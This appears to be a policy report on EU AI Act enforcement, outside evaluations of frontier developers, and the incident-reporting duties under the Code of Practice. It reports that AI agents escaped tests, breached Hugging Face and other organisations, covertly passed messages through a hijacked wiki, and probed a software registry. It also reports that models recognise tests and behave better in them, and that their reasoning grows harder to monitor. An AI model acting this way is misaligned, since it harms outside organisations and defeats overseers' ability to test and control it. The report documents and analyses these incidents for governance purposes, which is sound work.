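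Outside reviewers have more recently begun to assess developers' written arguments, and this has led to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public report to be updated to match the second. METR (2026) likewise reviewed the published text of the February Risk Report and then a planned revision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's own research suggested that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

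Governments did some of the outside testing. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that have evaluated its models, and both had already tested Opus 4. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes one of the UK institute's methods. The researchers placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at a leading AI company and checked whether the models tried to sabotage safety research. They also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

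METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked beyond individual releases and assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Meta took part although it had not signed the Code, so a company's willingness to admit evaluators does not depend on signing it.

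Published outside testing focuses heavily on misalignment and automated research. It covers weapons, cyber offence and manipulation less, partly because publishing those tests in detail could help attackers.

### How Anthropic understated the acceleration of its research

A revealing outside assessment in 2026 concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which was close to a threshold the company watches for. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, because a company whose models improve that fast has less time to test each one. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

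The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

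METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Anthropic's public statement was therefore close to its best estimate, but did not show how narrow and uncertain the margin was.

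METR could say this because it had unusually deep access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to run those models.

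METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the case uses a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this drop among the important limitations.

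The pace of progress can double without AI alone doubling it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in the Opus 5.5 card that it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI, but the estimate is rough enough that the true figure could be above or below 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

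Readers can't fully check either view. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, but it thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

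This case matters for the Code because the value of an outside evaluation depends on how much the evaluator could see. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 card that outside testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. That testing was, or included, METR's ten-day exercise. With eleven weeks and internal data, METR was considerably more worried. A table that records only whether a card names an independent evaluator would miss this difference in access.

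### Longer cards and models that recognise tests

Anthropic's system cards have roughly doubled in length, from about 120 pages for Opus 4 to 150 for Opus 4.5 and 244 for Opus 4.8, by Mowshowitz's count in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The growth began before the Commission could enforce the rules, and changes in the models explain much of it. A model that works alone for hours needs tests of long tasks, hidden instructions and irreversible actions that made little sense for a chatbot. The Code evidently doesn't determine the length, since OpenAI also signed it and still publishes much shorter cards, which Mowshowitz called "stingy" by comparison in *GPT 5.5*.

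Old tests also become less useful as models become more capable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic had to find other evidence, such as the pace of its own progress. A new entry in a system card may therefore replace a test that is no longer informative.

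Scores from different system cards are hard to compare even when the tests share a name. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Results came from a single party for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

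A model may also behave better in alignment tests because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly when Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness. Opus 5.5 later achieved the best score of any model on Anthropic's behavioural audit, but the score alone can't show whether its behaviour improved or it became better at spotting the audit. OpenAI similarly cautioned in the Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

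Tests of filters suffer less from this problem. A filter is usually a separate program that checks what goes into and comes out of a model, so it should work the same way during a test as in normal use. The spread of strengthened filters from weapons to cyber offence is therefore firmer evidence of change than a better alignment score, provided that somebody checks that the filters are switched on.

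## What has the AI Office asked for since enforcement began, and what stays confidential?

Under the Code, developers give their fullest safety documents to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. System cards and published evaluations are therefore an incomplete sample of developers' practice, and a skewed one, because companies choose most of what they contain. The unpublished material may look better than what is public, since companies have good reason not to publicize their security measures. It may also look worse, as when Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was closer to the company's warning threshold than its public statement suggested.

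### Who can read which document

| Document | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, who is responsible for risk | The AI Office, without redactions; the public may get a summary |
| Model Report | Why one model's risks are acceptable, with test results, sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
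| Technical documentation | Details of the model and how the company developed it | The AI Office, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | What they need in order to use it and meet their own duties | Those companies |
| Serious-incident report | What happened and how the developer may correct it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Summary of training content | An overview of the data used in training | Everyone |
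| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards, as the developer chooses to present them | Everyone |

The European Commission says national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information on their behalf. Non-signatories such as Meta have not promised to send Model Reports, so the AI Office may not see in detail how they test their models until it makes a formal request.

Developers submit documents through EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality and integrity. If the Commission opens a case, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure and generally forbids disclosure of business secrets. A company under investigation can't see the file until the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings. Even then, the unredacted documents go only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company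 has named in advance.

There are good reasons for this confidentiality. Full results from a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a detailed account of security measures could help someone steal the model. But it also means outsiders can't check whether a Model Report is any good, or whether the AI Office read it critically. Most of what they know about enforcement comes from Commission spokespeople, press reports and a lawyer who represents some of the companies.

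### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. The law requires such a request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

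A week later the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only 22 companies had signed all or part of the Code by then, so at least nine recipients had not signed any of it. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star, described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

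Accounts differ on who had to answer the safety questions. MLex described one set of requests, covering safety, security and training. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, described two sets, one asking more than 30 companies about copyright and the other asking selected developers of the most advanced models about security. Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which may reconcile the two accounts.

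Nemko Digital lists the subjects of the security questions:

- protection of models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that outside evaluators receive;
- what the company did about the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- monitoring of how people use a model after release.

The questions about evaluators ask for more than most public documents disclose. OpenAI's confidential answer, for example, could reveal much more than its public compliance framework, which says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

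Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. A company's absence from the list could therefore mean it had cooperated early. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none responded before publication. The answers to the August questions remain confidential.

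A request can still affect practice before anyone outside the company sees the answer. The Commission can fine the company for a wrong answer, so someone there has to check the facts. Anthropic wrongly believed for eleven months that its biological filters covered contractors' traffic, and a specific question about coverage might have exposed the error sooner. There is no evidence yet that the August requests have uncovered similar errors.

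### What can follow a request

The Commission can test models as well as ask about them. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, allows it to demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. Its evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. METR, by comparison, had remote access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days.

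The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before appointing them, it must consider their ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but it may be awkward because the organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models gained it by working with the developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude these organisations.

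The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and it can make the developer's own promises binding. Its closest power to a veto over a release is that it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. It can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. A copy of the law, DATUREX's *Art. 101 AI Act*, also lists failing to answer a request, giving misleading information, ignoring a required measure and refusing access to a model as grounds for a fine. A developer with good safeguards could therefore still be fined for how it responds to a request. The maximum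 fine is usually 3% of turnover, but it is €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office can also hear from people other than the developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. These matter because nearly everything else the AI Office receives comes from the developer it is supervising.

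### The summer incidents and the duty to report

The first serious test of the reporting duty began shortly before enforcement did. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Its agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, had been running in an internal evaluation. Later that month Anthropic said its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

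Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). It was less clear that the AI Act required the companies to report what had happened.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy institute cep, argues that this leaves a gap, because the evaluation was internal and the affected model was unreleased. It adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to developers of models already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents.

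MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though nobody has settled how that applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. One could argue that the test stops being contained once the model attacks a real company, but a developer could answer that the exemption depends on the kind of test it set out to run.

In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face case but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Whether a developer has to report could depend on chance. The Hugging Face case involved a released model, but if OpenAI had used only the unreleased one, it would have had a much stronger argument that it didn't have to report the same breach. This is a serious weakness in the rules, because developers often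 discover dangerous new abilities while testing models they haven't yet released.

Where the duty applies, the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on the day Hugging Face announced the attack, the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about it. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but whether it did so on time would depend on when it learned of its agents' role.

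Two more cases, both involving OpenAI agents, became public in September. In one, agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. In the other, outside researchers said agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw.

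| Incident | How the public learned of it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | Anthropic | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI agents occupy a wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | Outside researchers | None as of 18 September |

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report the case. Both seem to draw on the same Commission comments, in which Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about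 planned measures. One outlet may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, because the worst case is the only one it clearly reported. That is plausible, but the wiki case is also hard to classify, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The Code's deadlines all depend on a type of harm, so a model can do something alarming for weeks without triggering a deadline.

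The duty also works poorly when a developer doesn't notice what its models are doing. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that official reporting appears to have important gaps, because the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident. OpenAI's voluntary inquiry produced useful lessons, but its limited scope left important questions open. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) also says that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

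GovAI reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's SB 53. If Herbosch is right, EU law did require a report, and OpenAI sent one. That is fairly good evidence that the EU rules affected incident handling. It is weaker evidence that they increased openness, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI might have told regulators anyway.

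Reporting should become easier with practice. The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against filing one.

### The October and November questions

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks. A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s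 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson listed the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

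These questions come closer than any public document to measuring changes in practice. A good answer would describe what the company did before the incidents and what it does now, but it would not isolate the effect of the law, because a company that has just broken into someone else's systems has many reasons to change. Bot Mutiny, for example, lists a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach among related events.

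OpenAI's own publications may have partly prompted the question about monitoring. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A system card can give the AI Office a starting point for confidential questions even when it leaves the problem unresolved.

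On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So both companies have answered, but the public doesn't know what they wrote.

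Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. It could make that case even if the companies had reported the incidents on time, but the exemption for research might still apply. Both companies may now become the first developers to face formal investigations under these rules, even though they signed the whole Code.

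### What the companies changed and what they credited

OpenAI's most drastic known response was to halt development and testing of its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks. It also strengthened security and monitoring. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes these measures to the Hugging Face breach. The halt is consistent with OpenAI's commitments under the Code, but OpenAI would have had strong reasons to stop even without the Code, because its agents had just hacked another business.

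On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment incidents faster and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour. It had promised such a framework eleven days earlier, when it confirmed the wiki incident and said the industry was overdue for agreed reporting standards. The framework is the company's clearest public change in incident handling. OpenAI presented it as a response to the incident and the lack of industry standards, rather than to the AI Act. The EU may still have had some influence, because the Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. A fast internal process would also help OpenAI meet a five-day deadline.

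Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The essay called for developers to pace their work on the most advanced models. Martino Lena points out that only a few days earlier Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute pre-release access. She says good faith, commercial judgement or external pressure could have motivated either decision. Anthropic's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also included situations based on real incidents, which suggests the company was learning from events more than meeting a legal requirement.

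Euractiv reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers agreed in mid-September to strengthen their safety efforts, after Amodei had called for coordination. Current and former employees had also voiced concerns in public. Because so many pressures came within a few weeks, the companies' stated reasons don't reliably show how much the law contributed. The Commission may eventually know more about this than the public does, because it has been in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to alignment and control techniques.

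### Cooperation or verification

Mätzler, who represents developers of general-purpose models, calls the Commission's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". Article 91 allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a company before sending it a request. Cooperation suits a new regulator that needs to learn how the companies work, and a developer may share more in conversation than its lawyers would put in a formal answer.

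Its weakness is that the regulator learns mainly what developers tell it. In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises the letter, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as claims about computing power used or test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of a model from the market.

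The letter's argument is good even if every developer is honest. Anthropic was wrong about its own filters, and outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the wiki. The Commission already has most of the legal powers it would need, since it can demand model weights and employee-level access, but it may not have enough people able to use them. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

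Access would not settle every dispute. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of Astra's capabilities. If the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI scored it as capable of the task. This is cautious, and a company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower level of danger from the same behaviour. An inspector could verify both companies' figures and still compare them wrongly. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and that each company have to disclose and explain its choice. This would make results easier to compare, but it deliberately leaves open which choice is right.

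The Commission has also begun to publish more detail about what compliance should look like. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on 28 October, interprets the Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also covers the Code's requirement that companies promote a healthy attitude to risk. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles.

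The checklist addresses a weakness in the public frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which don't make clear who can block a release. The AI Office could use a common list of roles to ask both companies who fills each one and compare the answers.

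## Do developers that signed behave differently from those that did not?

If signing the Code changes how a company works, signatories should have improved more since August 2025 than companies that stayed out. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign any of it.

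Two non-profits have each used a single method to assess companies from all three groups. SaferAI scored published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute graded a wider range of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI come first in both assessments, but they were ahead before the EU duties began, and several signatories rank below Meta.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. Each area counts for a quarter of the total, and within each area the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 meant no mention and 100% meant exemplary. Firm commitments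 ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others then checked every score for consistency.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
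| G42 | No | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | No | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Safety chapter | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
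| Cohere | Yes | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is, since the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades.

The six full signatories score about 22% on average and the five non-signatories about 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, because the other four signatories also average 16%. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whose framework relied more on discretionary phrases. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

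Risk analysis and evaluation was the weakest area. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it, and combining the best practices from all of them would yield only 39%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on ways of assuring that a capable model will not act against its developers, with a median of 6%. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, so signatories did no better than the others on this point, even though the Code relies heavily on such evaluators.

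SaferAI scored what companies promised, which can differ from what they did. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The scores also predate the large policy rewrites of early 2026, including Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the figures above are best read as a baseline from around the time the EU duties began.

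### Company documents beside the Code

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures. It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

| Subject | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Weapons and AI research at all three; cyber offence at OpenAI and Google; manipulation at Google only | Malicious use and loss of control | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
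| Search for unknown risks | Mostly general adversarial testing | No specific process | Workshops with experts |
| Models of how harm would occur | A description of the approach, without the models | Five critical steps towards a chemical or biological weapon | Threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome |
| Safeguards | Named types of attacker at Anthropic; examples at OpenAI; no fixed security measures at Google | Filters and training, with no link to thresholds | Examples only |
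| Who decides on release | Named roles or bodies | No clear process | A leadership team with no named members |
| Audit | Security audits at Anthropic and OpenAI | None | None |

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta and xAI good marks for explaining how a model might cause a catastrophe. SaferAI gave them its two highest scores for modelling risks, 41% for Meta and 31% for xAI, and no other company got more than 29%. For unknown risks, the Institute credited Meta's workshops, but SaferAI wanted open-ended testing designed to find new kinds of risk and gave every company 10% or less.

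The Future of Life Institute found little firm detail about safeguards, even among signatories. Anthropic described its stronger protections mainly as outcomes to achieve, without measurable procedures. Meta had not updated the system card for its Llama 4 Maverick model to reflect its framework.

Signatories had the clearest advantage in governance, mainly because of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both named who advises, who decides and who oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute had to use the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework to identify the company's decision-making bodies, which may help explain why SaferAI gave Google a lower governance score than Meta or xAI.

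### How the grades changed by mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts gave grades in six areas. The overall score is the average of these grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The table compares the results with the December 2025 edition.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, mid-2026 | Safety framework, mid-2026 |
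|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | No | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba | No | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Meta was the only company whose grade rose. It moved from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Signatories hold the top three places and the bottom one, so the gap between two signatories, Anthropic and Mistral, is larger than any gap between a signatory and a non-signatory.

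Small changes in these grades mean little, because the 2026 edition added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and the panel gained a member. Part of xAI's fall was unrelated to the risks the Code specifies, since reviewers also criticised its Grok chatbot for generating sexual images of minors. Signing the Code is one of the 37 indicators, which gives signatories a slight advantage, though Mistral signed and still came last.

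Reviewers also found weaknesses both in companies that signed and in those that did not. No company had run trials on the models under review to measure how much they helped people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad internal use.

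### xAI after signing the safety chapter

xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the EU duties began. It defined a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it assigned individual risks to named "risk owners". But it also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its February draft. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. Had xAI kept them, it would have been in breach of its own framework on the day it published it, unless it had added safeguards.

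xAI's framework linked releases to benchmark results but let the company proceed despite poor results, because the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The Code also lets a company set its own limit on risk, but it requires someone to oversee the process. The Future of Life Institute could not identify an oversight body in xAI's framework.

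By December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with meaningful progress towards a structured framework, but criticised it for covering a narrow range of risks. xAI updated the framework document again before June 2026. Reviewers still found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and no test data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey.

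xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller framework in confidence. But its public record is a poor advertisement for the effect of signing. By mid-2026 its published framework still lacked basic parts of what the safety chapter describes.

### Meta's refusal and what it published afterwards

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Neither objection implied that Meta would stop testing its models. Meta had issued version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* four days after the Commission published the Code, and the framework cited the voluntary Seoul commitments as its basis.

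The larger change came on 7 April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control to the risks already covered, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It made a Director of Alignment and Risk, supervised by the Chief AI Officer, responsible for assessments and reports, where Meta had previously referred only to an unnamed leadership team. Meta also promised a preparedness report with each new frontier model and, "as appropriate", summaries for the authorities of the risks from models it uses internally.

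Several passages in Meta's framework closely resemble the Code. Meta promises the director "human, financial, and computational resources", the same three kinds the Code requires. It will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner under nearly the same "materially undermined" test that Google DeepMind, a signatory, adopted ten days later. Meta defines loss of control as losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" an AI system, which adds only "contain" to the Code's list. These similarities suggest that the Code influenced Meta even though it had refused to sign, but Meta may also have been preparing to explain to the AI Office how it meets its legal duties by other means.

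Meta also departed from the EU rules by using California's compute threshold instead of the EU's lower one, though it covers smaller models that are likely to be especially capable in one of its risk areas. It doesn't list harmful manipulation as a risk. Meta includes a risk only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it says it handles more gradual harms through other processes. Meta did not sign the Code but has the same duties under the AI Act as OpenAI and Anthropic, so its omission supports the view that the Code, more than the Act, led those two companies to list manipulation. xAI is an exception, because it signed the Code but did not list manipulation.

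Meta's new framework is stricter in some ways and looser in others. Previously, a model reached the higher risk levels only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model usually qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should need safeguards. But Meta changed its response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still says it will continue developing a critical-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down, so the change in practice may be smaller than the change in wording.

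According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies weakened earlier promises to pause. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the Code and the fourth, Meta, did not, so signing did not keep these promises in place. Meta's change came six weeks after Anthropic's, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

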